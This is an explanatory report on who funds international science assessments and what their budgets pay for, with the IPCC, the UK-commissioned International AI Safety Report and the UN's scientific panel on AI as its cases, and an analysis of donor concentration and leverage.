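# Who pays for international science assessments, and what the money buys: the AI panels, the IPCC and comparable bodies

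## What does an international science assessment cost, and how can it be paid for?

An international science assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for governments. The experts judge how strong the evidence is, note where researchers disagree and present the findings in a form officials can use. The organisations or projects that produce assessments, called assessment bodies, do no new research and cost little by the standards of public spending, but most depend on a few funders who can stop giving at any time.

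The best-known body for international science assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 1988. It has 195 member governments. Each report cycle takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The current, seventh cycle runs to 2029.

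Artificial intelligence (AI) has two such bodies, both recent. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) as a result of the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with a writing team of more than 30 people and advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

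The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025. The panel's founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for 40 experts to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and to give governments one summary report a year. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

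### What the money buys

The IPCC does not pay its authors. Universities, institutes and government laboratories go on paying their salaries while they write, which is probably the largest contribution anyone makes to the IPCC, and no donor table counts it. What remains is the cost of bringing people together and of turning their drafts into finished documents. The IPCC (2025) proposed this budget for 2026, in Swiss francs (CHF), each worth somewhat more than a US dollar:

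| Purpose | CHF | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of authors and other experts | 4,843,800 | 40% |
| Secretariat | 3,181,139 | 26% |
| Editing, publications, communication, data and other items | 2,024,378 | 17% |
| Sessions of member governments and of the elected leadership | 2,014,800 | 17% |
| Total | 12,064,117 | 100% |

Travel accounts for more of this budget than is clear from the headings. The money comes from a trust fund, an account held by a host organisation (here the WMO) that donors pay into and the body may spend only on its own work. The fund pays for journeys by people from developing countries and "economies in transition", mostly formerly communist states, at a standard CHF 4,000 each. A four-day session of member governments costs CHF 280,000 to run, at CHF 70,000 a day, plus CHF 480,000 for 120 journeys. A meeting of lead authors with 130 supported journeys costs CHF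 520,000 in travel, plus 17% for meeting costs. All such travel lines for 2026 add up to CHF 5.5 million, or 45% of the budget, and including the 17% allowance brings the share to just over half.

Not all of this is spent. The trust fund paid for only 78 of the 323 participants to travel to the Lima session in October 2025, and those 78 included staff and translators, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). Still, whether a poor country has anyone at a session depends largely on travel support. In 2024 governments asked what it would cost to support more delegates, especially at the sessions that approve reports, and the IPCC responded in *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025). At the standard rate, one more delegate from each of 100 countries would add CHF 400,000 to the cost of every session.

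The secretariat is the paid staff who organise meetings, drafting, review and publication. Salaries take about CHF 2.5 million of the IPCC's secretariat budget, and most of the rest goes to the WMO for administration, computing and utilities. Bengio and colleagues list 14 people in the Safety Report's secretariat. Nine are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five are at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Staff of the UN's digital office do this work for the UN panel with colleagues from two UN agencies. They handle logistics and administration and give other support when the experts ask, but the United Nations' *FAQ* rules out any UN review or approval of the findings.

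Each IPCC working group has a technical support unit, whose staff help the authors manage drafts and review comments. Governments host these units, so the trust fund does not pay most of their cost. The Safety Report also uses paid writers. *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, calls for a contractor to recruit, employ and pay technical specialists "to write content", along with graphic designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. The report must appear within a year, which makes it hard to wait for volunteers to find the time.

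Publishing in several languages adds to the cost. The IPCC set aside CHF 662,690 for technical editing in five languages in 2026. The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) gives a more exact price for translation in its cost estimate for a proposed 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war. A 40,000-word report in the six official languages would cost $115,100, or nearly $2.90 for each word of the original. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued the summary of its preliminary report in all six languages, but its *Preliminary Report* page offers the full text only in English and French.

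The nuclear-war panel is at the cheap end, with $300,100 in extra spending over three years. Its members would work unpaid and consult largely online, the costing covers travel only for the chair, and existing UN staff would do the rest of the work. The IPCC (2026) set out its own minimum in a fundraising paper of March 2026. Under these "severe" cuts, every meeting would move online from 2027, and nobody would edit, translate or print the reports of the present cycle. Spending in 2027 would fall from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million, close to the cost of the secretariat alone. The science might survive these cuts, but readers who need a language other than English would lose most.

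Online work also has limits for the authors. In June 2026, Bengio told the General Assembly that most members of the UN panel had two or three video meetings a week that spring (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He nevertheless credited a single retreat in Madrid with settling the report's structure and producing the small editorial group that handled urgent decisions, and he asked states to keep paying for such meetings. As a co-chair asking for money, Bengio is not a neutral witness, but his account is specific enough to be believable.

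All these sums are tiny compared with the scale of what is being assessed. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The UK's contract for the second Safety Report was worth £720,000, or about one dollar for every 200,000 in a $200 billion building programme. That excludes civil servants' salaries, but even ten times the amount would be only about one dollar in 20,000. The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, and Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* describes its funding gap as small enough for a few wealthy countries to fill. The drawback of such low costs is that when one ministry can afford the whole bill, no other government has to contribute, and the body may end up with a single funder.

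### Who can stop the money, and how fast

*Dues* are payments that member states must make on an agreed scale. UN documents call them "assessed contributions", and they fund the UN's regular budget. No state may lawfully cancel its share because it dislikes one panel. Only the General Assembly as a whole can end a panel's funding, normally when it adopts the next annual budget. The Assembly must also approve new funding. UN officials found nothing in the 2025 budget that they could drop to make room for the nuclear-war panel, so the Assembly would have had to approve even the $61,400 for the first year. However, a state can pay its dues late, which may affect funding as quickly as a withdrawal. Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks* reports that late payments by China, the United States and others left the UN's climate secretariat so short of money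 that it cancelled events.

A *voluntary contribution* is money a donor chooses to give and may stop giving at any time, without a vote or notice. The United States, the IPCC's largest donor over its history, gave CHF 1.96 million in 2016 and nothing in 2017. Even without such a shock, the IPCC cannot know its income for a year in advance. PINA, the Pacific news association, reported from the Bonn climate meetings in mid-2026 that the IPCC had so far received 19% of its approved budget for the year. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that UN bodies with a stake in AI also compete for a shrinking pool of donations. A pledge over several years slows a donor's withdrawal. France promised the IPCC CHF 4.66 million in 2018 and paid it in four equal instalments from 2019 to 2022.

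*Earmarked money* is a voluntary contribution that the donor restricts to a named activity, product or post. In 2025 the IPCC added CHF 904,508 to its budget for a technical support unit in Malaysia, all from gifts that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had earmarked. The donor can end such support when the activity ends or the next instalment falls due, and the loss affects one identifiable piece of work. Until then, the secretariat cannot use the money to cover a gap elsewhere. Some earmarked money also goes unused for a time. The IPCC was still holding two payments of CHF 23,644 from the Trottier Family Foundation, which arrived in 2023 and 2024, because it had not yet met the conditions attached to them.

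*Pooled money* is contributions from several donors merged into one budget, so that nobody can trace a donor's share to a particular output. Each donor can still withhold its next payment as fast as before, but it cannot choose what gets cut. If a donor that gives 10% of the pool leaves, the body has 10% less to spend and decides for itself whether to cut a workshop, a translation or a staff post. A donor that objects to one chapter cannot stop paying for that chapter alone. Dues work the same way once they enter a common budget.

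An *in-kind contribution* is staff, premises, travel, computing or services provided in place of cash. The IPCC depends on such contributions for its two most senior officials, with the WMO paying the secretary and UNEP the deputy secretary. Governments lend meeting halls, host the technical support units and run data centres. The employer or host can withdraw its help, usually when a posting, lease or hosting agreement ends, and the body must then pay for what used to be free. This happened on a small scale when the WMO stopped donating part of its administrative services, and the IPCC moved CHF 300,000 a year in costs to its own trust fund from 2026.

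Under *a single government's contract*, one state buys the assessment as it would any other service. The UK did this for the Safety Report. According to the award notice, Find Tender's *International Resource*, it gave Mila the £720,000 contract directly, without a competition, to run from June 2025 to 31 March 2026. A minister had also extended Bengio's appointment as chair by 12 months. During its term, a contract is more secure than a gift because the supplier has a legal claim to payment for the work. But the government can end its funding by letting the contract expire. No other government has to agree, and none has a duty to take over.

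### Measuring dependence on a few payers

*Financial leverage* is the influence a payer gains because the body would suffer if the payer stopped or attached conditions. It depends a good deal on *donor concentration*, how far a body's income comes from its few largest payers. Economists measure the concentration of markets with the Herfindahl index, and the same arithmetic works for donors. Write each donor's share of income as a fraction sᵢ, square the fractions and add them up:

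H = Σ sᵢ²

Squaring gives large shares more weight than small ones. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of donors, which is how many donors giving equal amounts would produce the same concentration.

Suppose five donors give 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of a body's income. Then H = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the effective number of donors, 1/H, is about 3.8. The body's income is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than four equal donors. Five equal donors would give H = 0.2 and an effective number of five, while a single donor would give H = 1.

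The index measures how a body's income is divided, not how much income there is. If the 40% donor in the example leaves, the other four supply a third, a third, a sixth and a sixth of what remains. H rises only to 0.28 and the effective number falls from 3.8 to 3.6, although the body has lost two-fifths of its money. It is therefore useful to examine the largest single share separately, alongside the *reserve*, the cash a body holds back to cover a loss of income or an orderly closure. With a yearly income of 10 million and a reserve of 4 million, the body could replace its largest donor's contribution for one year. Without a reserve, it would have to cut spending at once, and the donor would have far more influence over it by threatening to leave.

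Donors may also withdraw together. If the two 20% donors in the example are close allies of the largest donor and would leave if it did, the three are better counted as one donor with 80%. H is then 0.66, and the effective number of donors drops to 1.5.

The IPCC records some multi-year pledges in the year they are made, so its table shows France giving 40% of contributions in 2018 and nothing for the next four years, when France was paying over a million francs a year. An average over several years is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single year. In-kind contributions are harder to correct for because a table of cash contributions omits them, including the salary of the IPCC's secretary.

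## Who pays for the International AI Safety Report, and what does the UK gain by it?

The Safety Report has one known cash payer, the UK government, so it scores 1 on the concentration index, the highest possible. The UK has paid through two contracts with Mila and also employs most of the secretariat. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a press release of January 2025, credits the report's mandate to more than 30 countries, including China, France and the United States. No country except the UK appears to have contributed cash.

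### Two contracts with Mila

The first contract was worth £200,000 and covered an interim and a final report, according to *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an award notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing office of the UK's energy and science ministries. The science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), concluded the contract on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. The writers had begun even earlier, since Mila's *Call for applications* offered one to two weeks of paid work in March 2024 for drafting sections of up to ten pages and revising them after review. Either Mila advanced the money or DSIT had an earlier arrangement with it that does not appear in the notice.

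DSIT held no competition for this contract and received one tender. The only explanation in the notice is that "technical reasons" made Mila the sole possible supplier.

The second contract, worth £720,000, ended on 31 March 2026 and was 3.6 times as large. The sum is modest for the 33 writers Bengio and colleagues list, who range from two lead writers to people who wrote single sections. Even if Mila had spent nothing on editing, design or administration, the contract would have come to less than £22,000 per writer. Most of them must have worked on the report part-time or been partly paid by their usual employers, which are mainly universities, research institutes and think tanks.

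In 2025 the team also published two shorter updates to the first edition. The second, the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has a number in DSIT's research series. The contract notices mention only the annual report, but the same money presumably paid for at least some of the work on the updates.

In its notice of April 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT) explained in more detail than before why it had not invited other bids. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that employing them through "Yoshua's organisation" created a direct link that no other supplier could offer. It also said that the work needed a specialist organisation able to recruit experts, and that Mila had the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

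The argument about accountability is the better of the two. If a ministry or a consultancy held the writers' contracts, it could drop a writer against the chair's wishes. The argument about expertise fits the result less well, because only one of the 33 writers in the 2026 edition lists Mila as an affiliation. Mila recruited nearly everyone from elsewhere, and a large university could probably have done the same.

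The arrangement created a possible conflict of interest, because Bengio had a leading role at the institute that received the money and, as chair, also decided the scope of the work and who would do it. DSIT recorded in the notice that it had prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, but the notice does not include it. The press release of January 2025 describes Bengio as Mila's scientific director. By February 2026 he was its scientific adviser and the scientific director of another organisation, LawZero, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). To give Mila a third contract without competition, the government would have to show that Mila's link to the chair was still close enough to justify one.

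### What the contracts leave out

On top of the two contracts, which come to £920,000, the government pays the nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The second contract may have covered the five at Mila, since it allowed for personnel other than writers, but this is not clear from the notices.

The report's total cost does not seem to be public. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the UK had commissioned the first edition and provided its secretariat, but he gave no cost. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the House of Lords, described the UK's role but also gave no figure, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

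The missing part could be roughly £720,000 a year, as much as the whole second contract. This assumes that each of the nine civil servants works full-time on the report and costs £80,000 a year, including pension and overheads. The true figure could be much lower, because the published list does not show who works on the report full-time.

Other governments contribute some of their experts' time. The UK government's list of advisory panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, includes Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo whom Brazil nominated. Their usual employers presumably pay their salaries while they read drafts. Eighteen companies also reviewed the 2026 edition, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. These are in-kind contributions of a sort,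 though none is large enough to keep the report going if the UK stopped paying.

### How much control the UK has

The UK holds the posts and the money, while the chair and the writers hold the pen:

| Matter | Who decides or provides it |
|---|---|
| Choice of chair | UK science secretary |
| Pay for writers, editors and designers | UK government, through Mila |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila |
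| Ownership of the text | The Crown, under an open licence |
| Final scope, choice of writers and senior advisers | The chair |
| Content | The chair and the writing team |
| Comments on drafts | Nominees of 29 countries and three international organisations; senior advisers; companies and civil society groups |

Ministers influence the report most strongly through the appointment of its chair. They have appointed Bengio for one edition at a time, so a minister could remove him by letting his term run out, without dismissing him or giving a reason. Mila would probably then lose the funding, because DSIT chose it on the ground that Bengio was both its director and the report's chair. That reason would no longer apply if the new chair came from another institute. One minister's decision could therefore change the report's leader, its contractor and the employer of its writers.

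Using this power would hurt the UK, however. Much of the report's authority comes from Bengio, whom the government itself promotes as the world's most cited computer scientist. He also co-chairs the UN panel, so he would still have a platform for any complaint. And DSIT has said publicly that no other supplier can do the job, which weakens any threat it makes against the current one.

The short contract could put a less visible kind of pressure on the writers. It expired eight weeks after the second edition came out, so anyone at Mila who hoped for a third edition knew while drafting the second that the UK would soon decide whether to pay again. Writers could bear this in mind without any official making a threat. There is no evidence that they did, but such caution would leave little trace.

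UK procurement rules did not require such a short term. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* notice describes another direct award, a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax. The parties signed it in January 2026, and it runs from 1 April 2026, the day after Mila's contract ended. DSIT may have had a good reason to treat the Safety Report differently, since it was looking for an international organisation to take the report over and a four-year contract with Mila could have made that harder.

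Running the secretariat gives the UK less formal power but more day-to-day contact with the work. The secretariat organises the review, so its staff are likely to see drafts and comments before other governments' nominees do. AISI, the institute that employs most of these staff, lists the report's chair, Bengio, on its advisory board. It also publishes its own research on AI risks, which the Safety Report may have to evaluate. None of this is improper, but a secretariat in an international organisation would be further from both the payer and the research.

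The Crown owns the 2026 edition but released it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate and republish it with an acknowledgement. Ownership therefore would not let a minister who disliked a finding take it out of circulation. The government withdrew the first edition from its own website only because the report had moved to a separate site.

### The checks on the payer

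The chair's powers are the main check on government influence. Under the terms DSIT published, Bengio decides the final scope, chooses the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and reviews the result. Bengio and colleagues write that the team that produced the report under his leadership "had full discretion over its content". The report also makes no policy recommendations, so ministers have less reason to interfere than if it assessed their laws.

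Most writers have other jobs, which also gives them some protection, because someone who earns a few weeks' pay from the report can afford to lose it. The two writers who list themselves as independent may depend on that pay more. One of the 33 works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, itself a UK public body.

The advisory panel lets other governments see what the UK is paying for. Countries that attended the Bletchley summit, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations nominate its members. The panel gives technical feedback but has no veto. Under the principles in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and it can record dissenting views if efforts to reach consensus fail.

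The panel is most useful as a check on the payer late in the process, when some 30 outsiders read a consolidated draft. If a passage that embarrassed the UK then disappeared, several of them would probably notice. They can do much less about earlier decisions, such as who chairs the report and which subjects it covers.

Membership of the panel has also been uneven. Australia had not yet nominated anyone in July 2025. In January 2025 the UK named the United States among the countries that had nominated experts, but the United States is missing from the list in the 2026 edition. Its absence may have reduced the report's political weight. No one has reported a loss of funding as a result, whereas a country that leaves the IPCC can withdraw a large contribution.

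There appears to be no documented case of the UK changing or suppressing a finding. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content. This statement and the one about full discretion may well be true, but neither is independent evidence, since the first comes from the government that pays for the report and the second from people whose work it commissioned.

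The change of scope between the two editions is the decision most open to suspicion. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most advanced AI systems. Between the two editions, the UK also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A sceptic could conclude that the report had followed its funder's priorities.

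Bengio gives a different explanation in his foreword. He says the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and wanted to complement the UN panel. The contents partly support him, since the 2026 edition still has sections on the labour market and human autonomy, which a government interested only in security would have had little reason to keep. It is also plausible that the team wanted to divide the work with the UN panel, because the General Assembly created the panel while the second edition was in preparation. Bengio's explanation is more likely on this evidence, though consultation with a funder can influence a report without anyone giving an order.

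### What the UK gets for its money

The clearest benefit is diplomatic standing. When Baroness Lloyd described what the UK does for international cooperation on AI, she included the secretariat alongside the summits that began at Bletchley. The report has also given each later summit a scientific document to discuss. The interim version appeared in time for Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition for Paris in February 2025 and the second for India in February 2026. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and a minister from India, the summit's host, each wrote a foreword to the second edition.

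The report is also useful at home. Kyle's letter to the committee opens with the government's economic growth plans, then cites the report for the view that people can safely enjoy AI's benefits only if someone manages its risks. This helps a government that wants to both promote and regulate AI. But because the report recommends no policies, ministers cannot claim that it endorses theirs.

The UK also gains some influence over timing and practical arrangements, and its officials get to know a large network of researchers. These benefits are hard to value, but £720,000 is a small sum for a document that many governments, including those of Brazil and China, have helped to review.

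### The search for a permanent home

In January 2025 the UK promised to provide the report's secretariat only "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and said Bengio would remain chair for that year. According to the page on the first edition, the UK had agreed this with the participating countries. The choice of a long-term home was to draw on discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and in the network of national AI safety institutes. Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, also called for the work to continue long term.

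The UK's promise covers the secretariat but not the writers' pay, which both contracts were meant to fund. It has no deadline or minimum budget, and it does not settle who decides whether a home is suitable. The UK could therefore keep its promise by leaving a few officials in place, even with no money for a new edition.

Baroness Lloyd answered the question in the Lords on 17 March 2026, two weeks before the contract ended. She said that the UK "is secretariat" to the report and did not mention a successor or a new contract.

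Four months later, in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, the ministry that had signed both contracts, and distributed its functions across Whitehall. The AI Security Institute, and with it most of the report's secretariat, was to move to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had still not allocated a "small number of policy areas" and that some staff did not know where they would work. The institute, however, had a place in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

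It is hard to tell whether this helps the report. A secretariat close to the prime minister may find it easier to get money and attention. Narayan kept the AI brief, now split between the prime minister's office and the business department, so at least one minister who knows the report remained in place. But the move puts the organisers of an independent assessment closer to the political centre of the government that pays for it. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus just as the ministry had recovered from earlier upheavals. A small international project with an expired contract could be overlooked during the reorganisation.

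As of early December 2026, the UK did not appear to have announced a contract for a third edition, an additional funder or a permanent home for the report. For the third edition to follow the second's timetable, Mila would have needed a new contract by about June 2026.

The lack of a notice is a worrying sign, but it does not prove that the money has stopped. The first contract became public only after the interim report had appeared. But the Procurement Act 2023 now normally requires a buyer to announce a direct award before making it, as DSIT did in April 2025, so another contract of similar size should have left a public record. The government could instead have given Mila a grant, which does not go through procurement, or another funder could be paying without having announced it.

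The 2026 edition was designed to complement the UN panel by covering a narrower set of risks in more depth. Moving the report to the panel might seem the obvious choice because Bengio already co-chairs it, but a merger would end that division of labour, and the panel has to raise its own money.

### One payer or many

Speed is the best argument for a single payer. The interim report came out six months after the Bletchley summit. The UN panel took about 11 months from its creation to its preliminary report, partly because the UN first had to fill it with experts its member states would accept. For the second edition of the UK-funded report, Mila's contract started six weeks after DSIT's first public notice. No other government had to agree to the funding, and Bengio didn't have to spend time raising money, as he has for the UN panel.

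When one minister commissions the report, Parliament also knows whom to question if it is late or poor. If 30 small donors funded it, each could blame the others. This advantage weakened in 2026, when the minister's department ceased to exist, but the Cabinet Office took over the institute, so some of the advantage remained.

A Conservative government commissioned the report in 2023, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 signed both contracts and spent much more on the second. This suggests that support for the report within the UK government extends beyond one minister. But ministers have had to make a new decision to fund each edition, and there is no known reserve to cover a year in which they decide against it or make no decision.

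The cash would be easy to replace. If the 29 countries and three organisations on the advisory panel split the cost of the second contract equally, each would pay £22,500, roughly what the IPCC budgets for six supported journeys. Collecting the money would be harder than affording it, because the 32 payers would need common accounts and a way to settle budget disputes, and some would probably want a say in choosing the chair.

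Two or three more governments could end the dependence on the UK with far less negotiation if they committed money for several years and replaced or shared the secretariat. A new donor could pay Mila within weeks, but finding and training nine people to coordinate a review by more than 100 experts would take longer. The UK has promised to keep providing the secretariat only until another host is found.

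## Who pays for the UN's scientific panel on AI?

The UN panel has more funders than the Safety Report, but less is publicly known about how much they give. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a US philanthropy funded by the eBay fortune, have given the panel money or in-kind support, and UN agencies lend it staff. The UN does not appear to have published a budget for the panel or the amount any of the four donors gave for its work.

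### The money clauses

The UN General Assembly dealt with the panel's finances in three short paragraphs of resolution 79/325. In paragraph 10, it asks the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates" and to draw on staff from across the UN system. This means the Assembly added nothing to the regular budget for the panel, and the Secretary-General has to move existing UN staff from other work at a time when the organisation is short of cash. The wording also made the panel easier to create than the proposed nuclear-war panel, because a body that runs on existing resources officially costs nothing extra.

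In paragraph 11, the Assembly encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting where the panel presents its report. It mentions travel support for people from developing countries in particular. Contributions are voluntary, and the only condition is that they be public "in the interest of full transparency". The Assembly set no limit on one donor's share, did not exclude companies whose products the panel assesses, and did not say whether donors may attach conditions. It also did not define "public", so the UN could argue that a list of names is enough. The more natural reading is that the UN must publish the amounts too, because the Assembly asked for the contributions, rather than the donors, to be public.

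Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The panel has no fixed closing date and would presumably carry on if the Assembly decided nothing. The first members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so the Assembly could close or redesign the panel before they finish. A government considering a three-year pledge has to allow for that possibility, and a cautious one will fund the panel one year at a time. Every member state will have one vote on the panel's future, whether or not it has contributed anything.

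### How negotiators arrived at them

Most of these limits entered the text late:

| Text (2025) | Secretariat | Voluntary contributions | Future of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, February | Within the UN | Not mentioned | Review possible |
| Zero draft, March | Draws on three named UN bodies | Invited | Review |
| Second revision, June | Existing resources only; no body named | Invited | Compulsory review |
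| Third revision, June | Existing resources only; working group of UN agencies named | Invited, and must be public | Assembly may decide on continuation |
| Resolution, August | As in the third revision | As in the third revision | As in the third revision |

Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, summarised governments' views in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper does not address who would pay. Three weeks later, the two countries proposed a secretariat that would draw on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Their draft did not limit funding to existing resources. Hosein Badran, who summarised it for an ICANN mailing list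 on internet governance, pointed out that the planned Dialogue would need dedicated new funding and that the source was unclear.

By June, negotiators had added the limit and removed the three names, as the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) shows. The third revision, issued later that month, added the duty to make gifts public. It also required experts to disclose conflicts of interest, which earlier text had only encouraged, so negotiators were probably worried about outside influence in general. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that the forum, a civil society coalition, called for a funding model that would prevent donors from shaping the panel's agenda, but the Assembly settled for requiring that gifts be made public.

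Negotiators also dropped a body that might have asked questions about money. The first revision, from May 2025, included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Negotiators had removed it by the next version. Oweke, who took part in the talks, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and that richer countries strongly opposed this.

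The IPCC produces a detailed public budget because its member governments meet to approve one. The UN panel has no equivalent meeting. Its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and states can ask about money then, but no one is required to show them accounts. The panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is, and its finances get less scrutiny as a result.

### The Digital Cooperation Fund

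The UN seeks donations for the panel through the Digital Cooperation Fund, a trust fund it launched in 2023. The fund also supports work on digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), open-source software and several other subjects. The appeal appears in the fund's annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The fund published targets of $4 million, $2 million and $1.5 million for three other projects but none for the panel, so a potential donor cannot tell from the report how much the panel needs or how much is missing.

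The Digital Cooperation Fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025) sets out the rules. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, part of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), holds the account and signs the agreements with donors. It takes 1% of each contribution. The UN organisations that spend the money normally take another 7% for overheads, which leaves roughly $920,000 of each $1 million for the work.

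A steering committee decides where the money goes. ODET chairs it, and the other voting members are UNDP and the United Nations University (UNU), a UN research institution. If the three cannot agree, ODET decides. Donors have no seat, but the committee may invite them to join a project's advisory group, which cannot make decisions.

The fund discourages earmarking. A donor may restrict a gift to a broad theme such as AI governance, but not to a single project or UN organisation, so on paper a government cannot use the fund to pay for the panel alone. The committee could spend a gift for AI governance on the panel, the Dialogue or another project. This is good protection against donors with strong preferences, but it makes it difficult to say whose money paid for the panel.

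The committee's members have a stake in how the fund's money is spent. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), which contains the certified accounts, shows that the fund had passed on $5.68 million by the end of 2025, half of it to the three organisations with votes. ODET received $1.76 million. Its head, Amandeep Gill, chairs the steering committee and coordinates the panel's secretariat. Gill therefore has a large say in how much money the panel gets and runs the office that would spend much of it. Such overlaps are common in UN trust funds and can help them act faster, but they leave donors and the public more dependent on good accounts.

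### What came in, and what the panel might cost

Contributions to the fund fell by 74% in 2025, the year the Assembly created the panel. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025) shows a drop from $5.47 million in 2024 to $1.42 million in 2025. Only three donors contributed that year: the Gates Foundation ($750,000), the Omidyar Network Fund ($400,000) and Switzerland ($270,417).

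The payments from Switzerland and the Gates Foundation were instalments of earlier commitments. The Digital Cooperation Fund's previous annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025), dates both commitments to 2024. The only new commitment came from Omidyar in September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the resolution. It accounts for the whole increase in total commitments, from $8.2 million in April 2025 to $8.6 million in March 2026. When the panel first met that March, no government had yet responded to paragraph 11 with a new commitment to the fund.

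The fund's donors look fairly diverse over its whole life, but less so in 2025. Twelve donors have contributed since 2023. The effective number of donors, calculated with the concentration index, is 7.9 over the fund's life and 2.5 for 2025 alone. The fund had also collected nearly all the money donors had pledged, so it could not count on older pledges for income in 2026.

The fund had $3.09 million in its account at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $2.88 million it had transferred to UN organisations during the year. This balance has to serve all the fund's themes, though it would be a comfortable reserve for the panel alone. The accounts do not show how much of it donors had restricted to infrastructure or software.

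The cost of an earlier group, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives some idea of what the panel needs. The fund paid for that body, whose 39 members met in person three times and in 2024 recommended creating a scientific panel. ODET's predecessor, OSET (2023), initially asked for $357,581 for the body. The final cost may have been higher, and the panel has more to do because it must report every year.

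A year of the panel, with two in-person meetings, would cost roughly $875,000, excluding staff the UN already employs. The 80 journeys to those meetings would cost about $400,000 at the IPCC's standard rate. Translation would add about $115,000 at the price the UN quoted for the nuclear-war panel's report, and three people to help with drafting would add $360,000, assuming $120,000 each. The total is small for a government, but it equals about three-fifths of what the fund took in for all its work in 2025.

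### Four donors and no amounts

In February 2026, just after the Assembly had appointed the experts, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026) urged states, industry and civil society to "contribute to the Panel's work", but did not specify whether this meant money. Five months later, the secretariat had thanked three of the UN's 193 member states by name for their contributions.

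On the last page of the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat acknowledges "financial and in-kind contributions" from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The Assembly had told the Secretary-General to rely on existing resources for the secretariat. Even allowing for the usual generosity of acknowledgements, this one implies that those resources were not enough to produce even the first report.

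The trust fund's accounts make it possible to trace some of this support:

| Donor | Paid into the trust fund by end of 2025 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $753,086 | Committed in December 2023, long before the panel existed |
| Japan | Nothing | None |
| Spain | Nothing | Offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting |
| Omidyar Network Fund | $750,000 | $400,000 of this came in 2025 |

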